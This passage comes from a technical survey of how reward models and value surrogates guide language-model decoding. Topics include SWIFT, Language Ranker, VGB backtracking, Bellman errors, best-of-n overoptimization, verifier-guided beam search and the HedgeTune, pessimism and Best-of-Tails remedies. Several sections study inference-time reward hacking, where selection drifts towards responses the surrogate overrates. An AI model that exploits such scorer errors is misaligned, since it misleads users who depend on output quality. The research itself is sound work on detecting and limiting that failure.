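SWIFT has an advantage over the off-the-shelf models because it learned from the same benchmark and the same generator's answers. The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison, and SWIFT's lead over it ranges from 0.6 points on GSM8K to 6.4 on MATH. But that model was only lightly fine-tuned, by adjusting a small set of added weights on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A more thoroughly trained reward model might narrow the gap.

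Guo and colleagues motivate the design with a simpler test, in which a linear classifier used averaged hidden states to predict whether an answer to a MATH problem was correct. It was right about 80% of the time at every layer. Some of that accuracy could come from recognising hard questions, so the best-of-n results are better evidence because they compare answers to the same question.

The head does not need all the layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version using four layers averaged 74.5% over the three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 74.6% for the full version. Where a provider hides the internal states but returns logits, a head trained on the logits alone averaged 52.8% on MATH, achieving about 60% of SWIFT's gain and roughly matching the best off-the-shelf reward model.

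Zhang and colleagues' Language Ranker uses less of the generator's output. It takes the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and of each answer, from a layer about 60% of the way up the generator. A small network compresses each state to 64 numbers and measures how well each answer matches the prompt. One version scores every answer separately, and another compares all the candidates with each other. Both have fewer than 0.4 million parameters. In the programming task, training took about a minute on a CPU, compared with 24 minutes on a data-centre GPU for an 8B reward model.

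The full reward models in the next table started from the same generator and were trained on the same tasks, so they are a closer match than most of the methods compared with SWIFT. Each selector chose among ten answers. The ranker is the version that compares candidates, and function calling means writing correct requests to other software.

| Generator and task | Single sample | Full reward model | Ranker | Recovered gain |
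|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 25.1 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python programs | 41.9 | 52.9 | 54.5 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, function calling | 10.6 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 75.9 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Python programs | 68.2 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, function calling | 65.2 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 0.90 |

With 500 to 1,000 test questions per task, most of the differences between the ranker and the full reward model could be due to chance. The ranker performs about as well at a tiny fraction of the size.

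The gain over a single sample is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens much more common and so lowers the quality of individual answers. Choosing the best of ten such answers solved 46.3% of MATH problems. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and excluded the least likely tokens, and the same Llama model solved 47.2% with a single answer. The prompts and the selection of problems differed, but choosing among ten answers sampled at 1.5 may be no better than writing one answer with ordinary settings. Majority voting over the high-temperature answers, which needs no training, came within 1.4 points of the ranker.

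The method also works without an answer key if another model supplies the labels. For general instructions, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 grade the training answers from 0 to 5. With an untuned Llama-3.1-8B generating the answers, the ranker raised the win rate against the tuned version from 19.0% to 30.7%. A full reward model raised it to 31.6%. The paper's results for Qwen are less reliable because five of the six figures match those for Llama on mathematics, which suggests a copying error.

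Unlike Weaver's small model, the ranker has been tested on tasks outside its training. Rankers trained on one of seven areas of mathematics scored at most 5.3 points lower on another area than rankers trained on that area. A ranker trained on mathematics reached 51.2% on Python programs, achieving 74% of the gain from training on programs, and one trained on programs achieved 86% of the gain on mathematics from training on mathematics.

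Some of this transfer may come from detecting broken answers rather than from judging mathematics or code. At a high temperature, some answers are likely to turn into nonsense or stop before giving a result, and a head that detects these failures would help on any task. Repeating the transfer test at an ordinary temperature, with only complete and well-formed answers, would show how much of the ability to recognise correct reasoning carries over.

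## How scoring errors grow with the length of a text

Choosing among finished answers takes one score per answer, so each answer is subject to only one scoring error. Token-by-token guidance uses a new score at every position, and small errors can add up to a large change in the whole text. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse this accumulation and propose a decoder that counteracts it by sometimes deleting tokens.

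These errors are measured in the exponentiated soft value, exp(v/β). For an all-or-nothing requirement, this is the base model's probability of meeting the requirement. With β = 0.1, a 10% error in exp(v/β) changes the soft value by about 0.01.

### Small errors at every token

In the task where the base model writes a, b and c with equal probability and a response must not contain c, the target distribution is an even mix of a and b. Suppose the surrogate overrates every prefix ending in a by 10% and is otherwise correct. The guided model still never writes c, but it chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 instead of 0.5.

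The table compares the number of a's under the target and under guidance. The last column gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of responses. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Length | Expected a's, target | Expected a's, guided | Standard deviation | Distance |
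|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The excess of a's grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the length. At 10,000 letters, the two distributions barely overlap. Every response still meets the requirement, so the error matters to users who need the right mix of texts, for example to test software on varied inputs, but not to those who need just one valid text.

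Random errors would not cancel out. If the surrogate overrated the letter a after some prefixes and b after others, with no pattern, the texts would contain equal numbers of both letters on average. But the decoder would still choose the overrated letter 52.4% of the time at each position, so the distance from the target would be the same as in the table.

A surrogate can also fail because its scores lag behind the text. In another example from the paper, the base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is 1 divided by the length. The target writes 1 with probability 0.73. The surrogate gives each prefix the value that was correct one letter earlier, so it is never wrong by more than a factor of two. But it gives both candidates for the next letter the same score, so the decoder follows the base model. The share of 1s stays at 0.50, and the recovered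 gain is zero. A reward model whose score drops only at the end of a faulty phrase would cause a similar problem.

### Scores that fit together

The exponentiated value of a prefix is the average of the exponentiated values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues call a surrogate consistent if it is the exact value function of some reward, even the wrong one, which requires this averaging rule to hold at every prefix. A consistent surrogate's intermediate scores cancel along a response, so the guided model samples from the target distribution for that reward. Only the errors in the scores of finished responses remain, and more decoding steps do not amplify them.

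For example, suppose the surrogate overrates every prefix that begins with *a* by 10%, instead of every prefix that ends with *a*. The size of the error is the same, but this surrogate is consistent. The guided model starts with *a* 52.4% of the time and chooses all later letters with the correct probabilities, so its distance from the target is 0.024 at any length. The surrogate in the table breaks the averaging rule because, when a prefix ends in *b*, the prefix's score is correct but the scores of its extensions average 5% too high.

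A scorer trained by regression is not necessarily consistent. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) notes that estimated values for diffusion models need not satisfy the consistency rule either.

Implicit rewards do satisfy this condition, because their exponentiated values are products of probability ratios between a tuned and an untuned model. Averaging the ratio over possible next tokens, weighted by the untuned model's probabilities, gives the sum of the tuned model's probabilities, which is always 1. Rohatgi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that implicit values guide single tokens better than explicit ones do.

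The explanation is incomplete because the averaging rule must hold under the probabilities of the model being steered. Suppose the small untuned model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which average 1 under the untuned model's probabilities. If the model being steered is a larger one that gives the tokens 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios average 1.48 under its probabilities, and the surrogate is no longer consistent. Liu, Zhou and colleagues steered four models, at least three of which were not the pair's own untuned model.

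A surrogate can be consistent without being useful. For example, one that gives every prefix the same score is perfectly consistent, because it is the exact value function of a constant reward, but it provides no guidance.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) measures a surrogate's accuracy by its violations of the averaging rule, known as Bellman errors. If the two sides of the rule never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε, token-by-token guidance is at most 2Tε from the target after T steps. In the letter example, ε is at least 0.05, so this worst-case bound is uninformative from ten letters on, although the actual distance at 100 letters is only 0.19.

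They also prove that, for any decoder that can only sample from the base model and query the surrogate, the worst-case time needed to get within a distance of 1/3 grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. With ε = 0.05, that factor is 26 for 100 steps and about 10^14 for 1,000. Avoiding exponential growth requires ε to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T. A step can be a whole sentence, so a long text need not have many steps, but the decoder then has to use the surrogate to choose among sentences.

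The limit does not rule out every surrogate with a Bellman error of 5%. In the hardest cases, the errors compound in one direction, and after 100 steps they can reach a factor of 1.05^100, or 131. In the letter example, no score is more than 10% wrong, so a better decoder can still correct the result. Zhu and Lu point out that training labels based on the scorer's own next estimate reduce Bellman errors, while labels based on the final reward reduce the total error.

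### Deleting tokens as well as adding them

The decoder that Rohatgi and colleagues propose is called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It generalises a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to constraint problems. VGB starts with an empty response and repeats these steps:

1. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the surrogate's exponentiated score for the prefix with that token added. Ordinary guidance uses the same weights.
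2. Give the deletion of the last token a weight equal to the exponentiated score of the current prefix.
3. Rescale all the weights to sum to 1, and draw one of the moves.

An empty response has nothing to delete, and deletion is the only possible move from a finished response. The analysed version of the method also stays at its current response half of the time, because the proof requires it.

When the scores are exact, the weights for adding each possible token sum to the weight for deleting the last one, so VGB is equally likely to add or delete. Errors in the scores shift this balance in a useful direction. In the letter example, VGB deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time if it is an a and 48.8% if it is a b, which offsets the surrogate's preference for a. In the example with late scores, the surrogate still doesn't help choose a letter, but VGB deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and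 a 1 with probability 0.41.

VGB's deletions correct the output exactly if it scores finished responses with the true reward. In the long run, VGB adds a given token to a given prefix as often as it deletes it, with a frequency proportional to the base probability of the longer text times its exponentiated score. Only one such addition leads to each finished response y, so the time spent there is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), as in the target distribution. The prefix scores affect how long the process takes and how much time it spends on unfinished text, but not the proportions among finished responses.

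This provably happens reasonably fast if every prefix score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. A run on a response of H tokens takes on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It ends at a finished response with a probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and otherwise the software starts again. For 100 tokens and 10% errors, each run takes about 15,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, and finishing a response takes up to 880 runs on average. Ordinary guidance takes 100 steps. A variant that stays longer at finished responses reduces the total from the order of H³ to H².

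Without the true reward, nothing corrects the surrogate's errors on finished text, so the output cannot converge to the target. The paper proves a weaker guarantee, called coverage, which holds even when the surrogate occasionally makes large errors. Except for responses that together make up a fraction δ of the target's probability, every response gets at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its probability under the target. With H = 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a good response may be 58,000 times less likely than it should be. The bound on the number of steps also rises to the order of H⁵, though the researchers did not try to optimise it.

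Coverage helps if the user can draw many responses and recognise the good ones. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest combining VGB with best-of-n to do this, but that also requires a scorer for finished text. The stronger guarantee applies when the reward model is slow or can score only finished text, because VGB needs it only for candidates that would complete the response. If the reward depends on an answer key that is missing, VGB guarantees only coverage.

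### What backtracking achieved in experiments

The experiments use a simpler version that outputs the first finished response it reaches. This avoids restarting, but it can bias the output, so the theorems do not cover it. Even this version is slow, because with exact scores it moves forwards and backwards equally often. Reaching a length of H tokens takes H² steps on average, or 1,024 steps for 32 tokens.

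In the letter task, the researchers trained small value networks on 500 to 10,000 samples and generated texts of 5 to 10 letters. Both VGB and ordinary guidance used the true reward at the end. VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from the target than ordinary guidance's, and the gap grew with length. The number of steps VGB took rose roughly with the square of the length when the value networks had plenty of training data, and considerably faster when they had little.

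Another synthetic task is designed to make the scorer detect failures late. The base model writes blocks of four or five binary digits. All but the last digit are random, and the last is 1 if the others contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A response succeeds only if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last digit therefore settles whether a block fails, but the failure is obvious only from the last digit. Neural networks are hard to train to tell odd counts from even ones, so for much of its training the scorer detects a failed block only at the last digit.

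Ordinary guidance then gets each block right half of the time, so with ten blocks about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. VGB can delete a failed block's last digits and try again. After the early stages of training, it found successful responses in less wall-clock time than ordinary guidance. The advantage increased with the number and length of the blocks.

For the bracket task, the researchers trained a small language model to write sequences of 32 correctly nested brackets, 80% of them square. They then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which it often failed to complete correctly, and trained the value network on 10,000 of its completions. Without access to the true reward, VGB reached a combination of accuracy and variety that neither of two block-wise methods matched at any setting. One method kept the highest-scoring block, and the other sampled blocks in proportion to their scores.

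VGB's result took about as much computation as choosing among 32 candidates per block, or about 544 steps for a 17-token completion, compared with 17 for ordinary guidance. A variant with momentum, which reduces aimless movement back and forth, used an amount of computation closer to that of eight candidates per block. On 12 other openings, where the base model succeeded 1% to 10% of the time, both VGB and ordinary guidance used the true reward at the end. After the first few rounds of scorer training, VGB matched the target's placement of opening brackets more closely than ordinary guidance did. It also took fewer steps than sampling complete responses until one was correct.

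In the code task, the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. Both methods again used the true reward at the end, and the researchers collected 1,000 valid test cases from each in 20 repetitions. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for ordinary guidance, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equally good at matching the types of objects in the tests and at avoiding duplicates (37.4% of test cases were distinct with VGB and 37.0% with ordinary guidance).

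Backtracking can also help without a trained scorer. In the last task, the same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter e. The usual method removes forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which can lead to a prefix with no natural continuation. VGB instead used a crude value, which was zero if the text already contained an e and otherwise α raised to the number of remaining tokens, where α is a constant between 0 and 1.

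With α = 0.6, VGB deletes the last token 43% of the time when allowed tokens hold 80% of the base model's next-token probability, and 60% of the time when they hold only 40%. It therefore tends to backtrack from prefixes where most natural continuations contain an e. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those of the usual method, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probabilities.

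The experiments support the claim that backtracking corrects errors, but they used only responses of at most 50 tokens and all-or-nothing rewards. The evidence for texts of thousands of tokens is still theoretical.

### Correcting whole responses

Zhu and Lu analyse a correction that works on complete responses and leaves ordinary guidance unchanged. The guided model writes one response, then another, and the software divides each one's probability under the target distribution by its probability under guidance. If the new response has the higher ratio, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, it replaces the old one with a probability equal to the new ratio divided by the old. This is the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way to correct a biased sampler. It needs the true reward for every complete response.

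In the letter example, each a in place of a b divides the ratio by 1.1. If the current response of 100 letters contains 48 a's and the new one 52, the software accepts the new one 68% of the time. It always accepts a replacement in the other direction. At 10,000 letters, two responses can easily differ by 70 a's, and the software then accepts the one with more a's about once in 800 attempts. Zhu and Lu's guarantee of fast convergence therefore requires Bellman errors that shrink in proportion to 1/T. VGB avoids this problem in the example because it corrects one letter at a time and no prefix score is more than 10% wrong.

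*Stein Guidance without Gradients* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to diffusion models without retraining the value model. It proves that the bound on the remaining error falls at least in proportion to the number of correction steps.

Sequential Monte Carlo, which draws several samples in parallel, can also correct scoring errors. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) explains that using the exact reward at the end preserves the target distribution, whatever the intermediate scores. A finite number of samples still leaves some bias, and poor intermediate scores make the results more variable.

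Zhu and Lu give a formula for how many parallel samples are enough. For 100 steps, Bellman errors of 1%, values that at most double or halve at each step, and a distance of 0.1 from the target, it gives about 12 million, which is probably far more than necessary. Halving the distance doubles the number of samples in the formula, whereas the Metropolis–Hastings correction needs only a fixed number of extra repetitions.

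### Which accuracy measures predict guided quality

Developers usually test a value model by its average error on text from the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which common error measures are tiny and guidance still fails. For a response of 40 binary digits, the cases work as follows:

- The average ratio between estimated and true values, on the base model's own text, can be within one part in a million of perfect. The error sits behind an opening of 20 zeros, which the base model writes about once in a million responses but the target always writes. The surrogate gives no clue to a single continuation that makes up half of the target.
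- The absolute error in the exponentiated value can be at most one in a million for every prefix. If only one of the 2^40 possible responses is correct, the true values early in the text are smaller than that. A surrogate that returns zero for the first 20 digits passes the test and gives the decoder nothing to follow.
- The mean squared error of the soft value can be small on text from both the base model and the target. In the researchers' construction, the surrogate misses a hidden sequence that accounts for at least a quarter of the target's probability. Without the true reward, no decoder can be sure of giving that sequence more than a minute fraction of the probability it should have, however long it runs.

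The condition that does guarantee coverage is that, over prefixes drawn from the target distribution, the average ratio of estimated to true value and the average of the inverse ratio both stay close to 1. This condition penalises severe underrating much more than a squared error does. Suppose the surrogate underrates one prefix in 1,000 by a factor of a million and is otherwise exact. The average inverse ratio is then about 1,001, while the root-mean-square error of the soft value is only 0.44β.

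A bound on absolute error can be enough if it is small compared with the base model's overall success rate on the prompt. The developer adds a small constant to every score so that the surrogate never wrongly rules out a good prefix. For example, if the success rate is 1% and no score is off by more than 0.001, adding 0.001 to every score makes the surrogate meet the coverage condition with ε = 0.2. The developer needs an estimate of the success rate to choose the constant.

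Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, show that mean squared error can still be informative when guidance is weak. For rewards between −R and R, they bound the distance from the target by

½ × exp(2R/β) × √(sum of the mean squared errors over all steps),

where the errors are in units of β and the averages are over the base model's text. The bound applies to diffusion models and to language models with a maximum response length.

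With R = 1, β = 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the distance is at most 0.37. With β = 0.5, the bound is 2.7, which is useless because a distance cannot exceed 1. The impossibility result of Rohatgi and colleagues does not contradict this bound, since it uses very strong guidance, with β at about 0.0003 for 100 tokens. A developer who reports a value model's squared error should therefore also report the β that the decoder will use.

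The developer can use the averaging rule to test the surrogate without knowing any true values. For each of a set of prefixes written by the guided model, the developer averages the surrogate's exponentiated scores over the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The result is then compared with the prefix's own exponentiated score. This takes little compute if the surrogate scores every next token in one pass. A useless constant score would also pass, so the developer also has to compare the surrogate's scores for finished responses with the true reward.

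## What happens when search relies more heavily on a surrogate

A surrogate's errors also matter more when the decoder searches harder, whatever the length of the text. A harder search draws more samples, compares more candidates at each step or uses a smaller β. This moves the output towards the responses with the highest surrogate scores, which are especially likely to be overrated.

Suppose best-of-n is applied to responses whose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the surrogate's score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then correlate with quality at 0.71. Choosing the best of 16 responses by true quality gives an average quality of 1.77, while choosing by the surrogate gives 0.71 × 1.77, or 1.25. The surrogate recovers 71% of the gain at every n, so average quality always improves with more samples,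 even though the gap widens from 0.52 at n = 16 to 0.95 at n = 1,000.

The same holds for β. With these distributions, exact guidance raises average quality by 1/β whether it follows the true reward or the surrogate. But the surrogate also pulls the output towards responses it overrates, which doubles the KL divergence from the base model. At equal KL divergence, the surrogate again recovers 0.71 of the gain from the true reward.

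### When a few scores are badly wrong

Quality can stop rising, or fall, if the surrogate makes rare but very large errors. Suppose 1% of responses get extremely high scores unrelated to their quality, which gives the errors a heavier tail. Or suppose those 1% are also bad, with an average quality of −2, so that the highest scores go to bad responses. The table gives the average quality of the selected response.

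| n | True reward | Surrogate, normal errors | 1% overrated at random | 1% overrated and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.15 | −1.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

If the overrated responses are no worse than the rest, a very large n removes the gain from guidance but does no further harm, because choosing by an irrelevant score is the same as choosing at random. Quality falls below the unguided level only if the highest scores go to bad responses.

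An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect either problem. The surrogate would pick the better of two random responses 75% of the time with normal errors and 74% of the time with the bad 1% included. But best-of-64 would choose one of the bad responses for 47% of prompts.

A smaller β has a similar effect, and the change can be abrupt. If the bad responses average 10 points higher than the others and both groups' scores have the same spread, the bad responses' share of the target distribution rises from 1% to 7% at β = 5, 60% at β = 2 and 99.6% at β = 1.

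Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained surrogates on preferences from a fixed reward model, which they used in place of human judgement. Later experiments still use this design.

### Why wider searches lose correct solutions

A surrogate can also cause a step-by-step search to discard correct partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates many complete solutions independently.

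At each step of the beam search, the language model generated eight continuations of each of b partial solutions, and the search kept the b continuations that a verifier scored highest. The verifiers were either outcome value models trained on final answers or process reward models trained on step labels. The language models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from GSM8K and MATH.

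On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one solution. At 16 solutions it was behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5%. On MATH it trailed by nearly 30% at 32 solutions. Search guided by outcome value models trailed by about 10% on GSM8K and 20% on MATH, also at 32 solutions. The next table shows how far search led or trailed repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath, by MATH problem difficulty.

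| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6% | +21.3% | +7.0% | +1.2% |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1% | −15.6% | −23.9% | −32.8% |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5% | +12.1% | +2.5% | +5.0% |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6% | −42.5% | −37.8% | −39.1% |

These figures compare coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. With one solution, coverage equals accuracy, so search's early advantage does not depend on having a checker. Coverage with 32 solutions is the accuracy a user would get with a perfect checker, and a user who has to select with another surrogate will get lower accuracy from either method. The paper does not report accuracy after such a selection, so it is unknown whether search would still trail.

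Comparing the methods by number of finished solutions also favours search, because it generates eight continuations for every one it keeps. With equal computation, repeated sampling could produce several times as many solutions, so its lead in coverage at 32 would probably be larger.

The main cause of the shortfall is early pruning. Yu and Li's team ran several rollouts from each partial solution and counted it as valid if any of them reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by outcome value models, the verifier had at some step rejected every valid partial solution available. Even a fairly reliable verifier can do this over a long solution. If each selection keeps at least one valid partial solution 97% of the time, the search still has one after ten selections only 74% of the time. Repeated sampling doesn't prune partial solutions, so an error in one solution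 doesn't affect the others.

Raising the number of candidate first steps to 256 gave more problems at least one valid step, but the verifier's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. A larger pool also contains more invalid steps that the verifier overrates, and these compete for the same b places.

Yu and colleagues replaced the strict ranking with random draws in which a path's chance of selection is proportional to exp(score/T). At T = 10, the draws kept at least one valid path more often than the ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on Level 5 problems absent from training. The verifier's training labels were 0 and 1. If its scores stay in that range, the best path is at most 1.11 times as likely to be drawn as the worst at T = 10, so the draw is almost uniform. One possible reason it did better is that the verifier's top choices are often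 near-copies with the same mistake. The test covered only the selection steps, so it does not show how many more problems the full search would solve.

### Finding the point where quality starts to fall

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this kind of decline. It considers selection methods with a strength setting, such as n, where increasing the setting raises both the average surrogate score and the KL divergence from the base model. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if the setting has a threshold beyond which the true reward is always lower than at the threshold, even though the surrogate score keeps rising. The largest such threshold is called the hacking threshold.

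The paper distinguishes four ways the true reward can change as the search gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. One of its theorems rules out any other pattern for best-of-n when the true reward is bounded.

A counterexample shows that this claim is too strong. Let u be the share of responses that the surrogate ranks below a given one, and let that response's true reward be u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. Quality then improves with rank up to about the 77th percentile, drops until about the 97th and recovers at the very top. The average true reward of best-of-n is

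n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100),

which is 0.42 at n = 1, 0.55 at n = 4, 0.45 at n = 25 and 0.92 at n = 1,000. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. A developer should therefore examine the whole affordable range of n and not stop at the first peak.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a remedy, HedgeTune, which needs one batch of responses scored by both the surrogate and the true reward. It converts the surrogate scores to ranks, then solves for the setting at which a slightly stronger search would leave the average true reward unchanged. It can tune n or the β of soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/β). Lowering β helps as long as higher scores still go with higher true reward among the responses the current setting picks.

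A third rule, best-of-Poisson, sets the number of samples to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. It has only one setting to tune. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the target distribution's at the same average score.

In a controlled test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They made the surrogate agree with the true reward except among the surrogate's highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

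A more realistic test used surrogates with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a larger reward model. Some of the training sets had 25% of their labels corrupted. Where true reward rose and then fell as search relied more on the surrogate, the tuned settings reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the surrogate disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best setting ignored it and sampled from the base model. The "true" reward was itself a learned model, so the test covers errors in copying that model but not errors the model shares with its copies.

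### Limiting the influence of high scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much quality any selection method can guarantee with an imperfect reward model. They measure regret, the average true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the method. The guarantee depends on ε, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's own text, and on the coverage coefficient C. C is the ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. If the comparison policy always gives one ideal response that the base model writes once in 400 attempts, C is 400. This coefficient differs from coverage in the beam-search experiments.

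For C of at least 16, no method can guarantee a regret below ¼ × ε × √C. With ε = 0.02 and C = 400, that limit is 0.1. The square root appears because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. An error of 0.4 confined to one response in 400 produces a root-mean-square error of 0.02.

By the same arithmetic, a large n is risky. The surrogate can overrate a group of responses that the base model writes once in n attempts by as much as ε√n, and best-of-n has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of them. With ε = 0.02, this limit is 0.2 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 2,500. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n can do as well as any method under a strict coverage condition, which limits the largest probability ratio and not just the average. Beyond a critical n, its performance provably degrades.

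The proposed alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the squared ratio of guided to base probability, so it penalises large increases in a response's probability much more heavily than the KL penalty does. Maximising the average score minus this penalty multiplies each response's base probability by a factor proportional to max(0, score − c), with c set so that the probabilities sum to 1. Above c, this factor grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

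For example, after converting scores to ranks between 0 and 1, one setting ignores the lowest 80% of responses and raises the factor linearly to 10 at the top. In the example where 1% of responses are overrated and bad, just under 10% of this setting's output is bad and its average quality is 0.87, while best-of-n never gets above about 0.8. With normal errors only, the same setting averages 1.17 and best-of-1,000 averages 2.29, so the cautious setting gives up a lot of quality if the surrogate is reliable.

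The decoder can apply this rule by drawing responses one at a time and accepting each with a probability equal to its factor divided by 10, which takes ten draws on average. A larger sample budget makes the decoder more likely to accept a response but does not make the selection any stronger, so quality does not decline as n grows. In one of the paper's tests on GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

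### Choosing how cautious to be for each prompt

One level of caution may not suit every prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it to how the surrogate's scores are distributed near their maximum. For scores s between 0 and 1, their method weights each candidate by

[1 + (α − 1) × s/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ sets the strength. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 it is a straight line. With λ = 0.1, a response scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 as α approaches 1, but only 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

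The method sets α by comparing the top K scores with the (K+1)th. It divides the (K+1)th score's distance from 1 by each top score's distance from 1, then averages the logarithms of these ratios to get κ. This average is large if many candidates score close to the maximum, which the researchers call a heavy tail. Then α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant. If the top four scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.92, and the fifth is 0.90, κ is 0.86, and with κ₀ = 0.1 the method uses a cautious α of 1.90. If the five scores are 0.50, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40, κ is 0.10 and α is 1.49.

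The experiments used three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with 1 to 1,024 samples. Best-of-n typically lost accuracy at large n, and the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peak accuracy than the pessimistic rule and avoided best-of-n's decline.

The comparison with pessimism may be unfair. As written in the paper, the pessimistic rule omits the constant c, so its weights are proportional to the scores. If the scores are uniformly distributed, that rule cannot select more strongly than best-of-2, however many samples it has. The exact chi-squared rule has no such limit, because a weaker penalty raises c and concentrates the output on the top scores. If the experiments used the rule as written, that limit could explain why the pessimistic baseline stopped improving so soon.

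The method also cannot distinguish a justified high score from an error. Many candidates may score near the maximum because the prompt is easy and most answers are good. Two surrogates with identical score distributions get the same α even if only one is accurate. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

### Calibrating a combination of scorers

A small set of labelled answers supplies the information that score distributions lack. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses 200 labelled questions to combine several scorers. Its method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), takes a weighted sum of the scores, each of which can be a reward or the log probability that a language model gives the answer. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the average true reward on the labelled questions. Weights can be negative,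 so a scorer that tends to prefer wrong answers can still be useful.

In one test, a vision-language model answered multiple-choice science questions with the help of an artificial surrogate whose accuracy the researchers could set. The model's own most likely answer was right 66.1% of the time. Following only the surrogate did very badly when the surrogate's accuracy was low. A calibrated combination of the two generally did better than either alone. When the surrogate's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the combination gave it a negative weight, and overall accuracy began to rise again as the surrogate got worse. A version limited to one non-negative weight, which the paper describes as essentially HedgeTune, could only reduce that weight to zero.

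On GSM8K, four small language models scored each other's answers without a reward model. The table gives percent accuracy on 1,119 held-out questions, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-n column uses whichever single model's score, or plain sum of scores, worked best.

| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best-of-n | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
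| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
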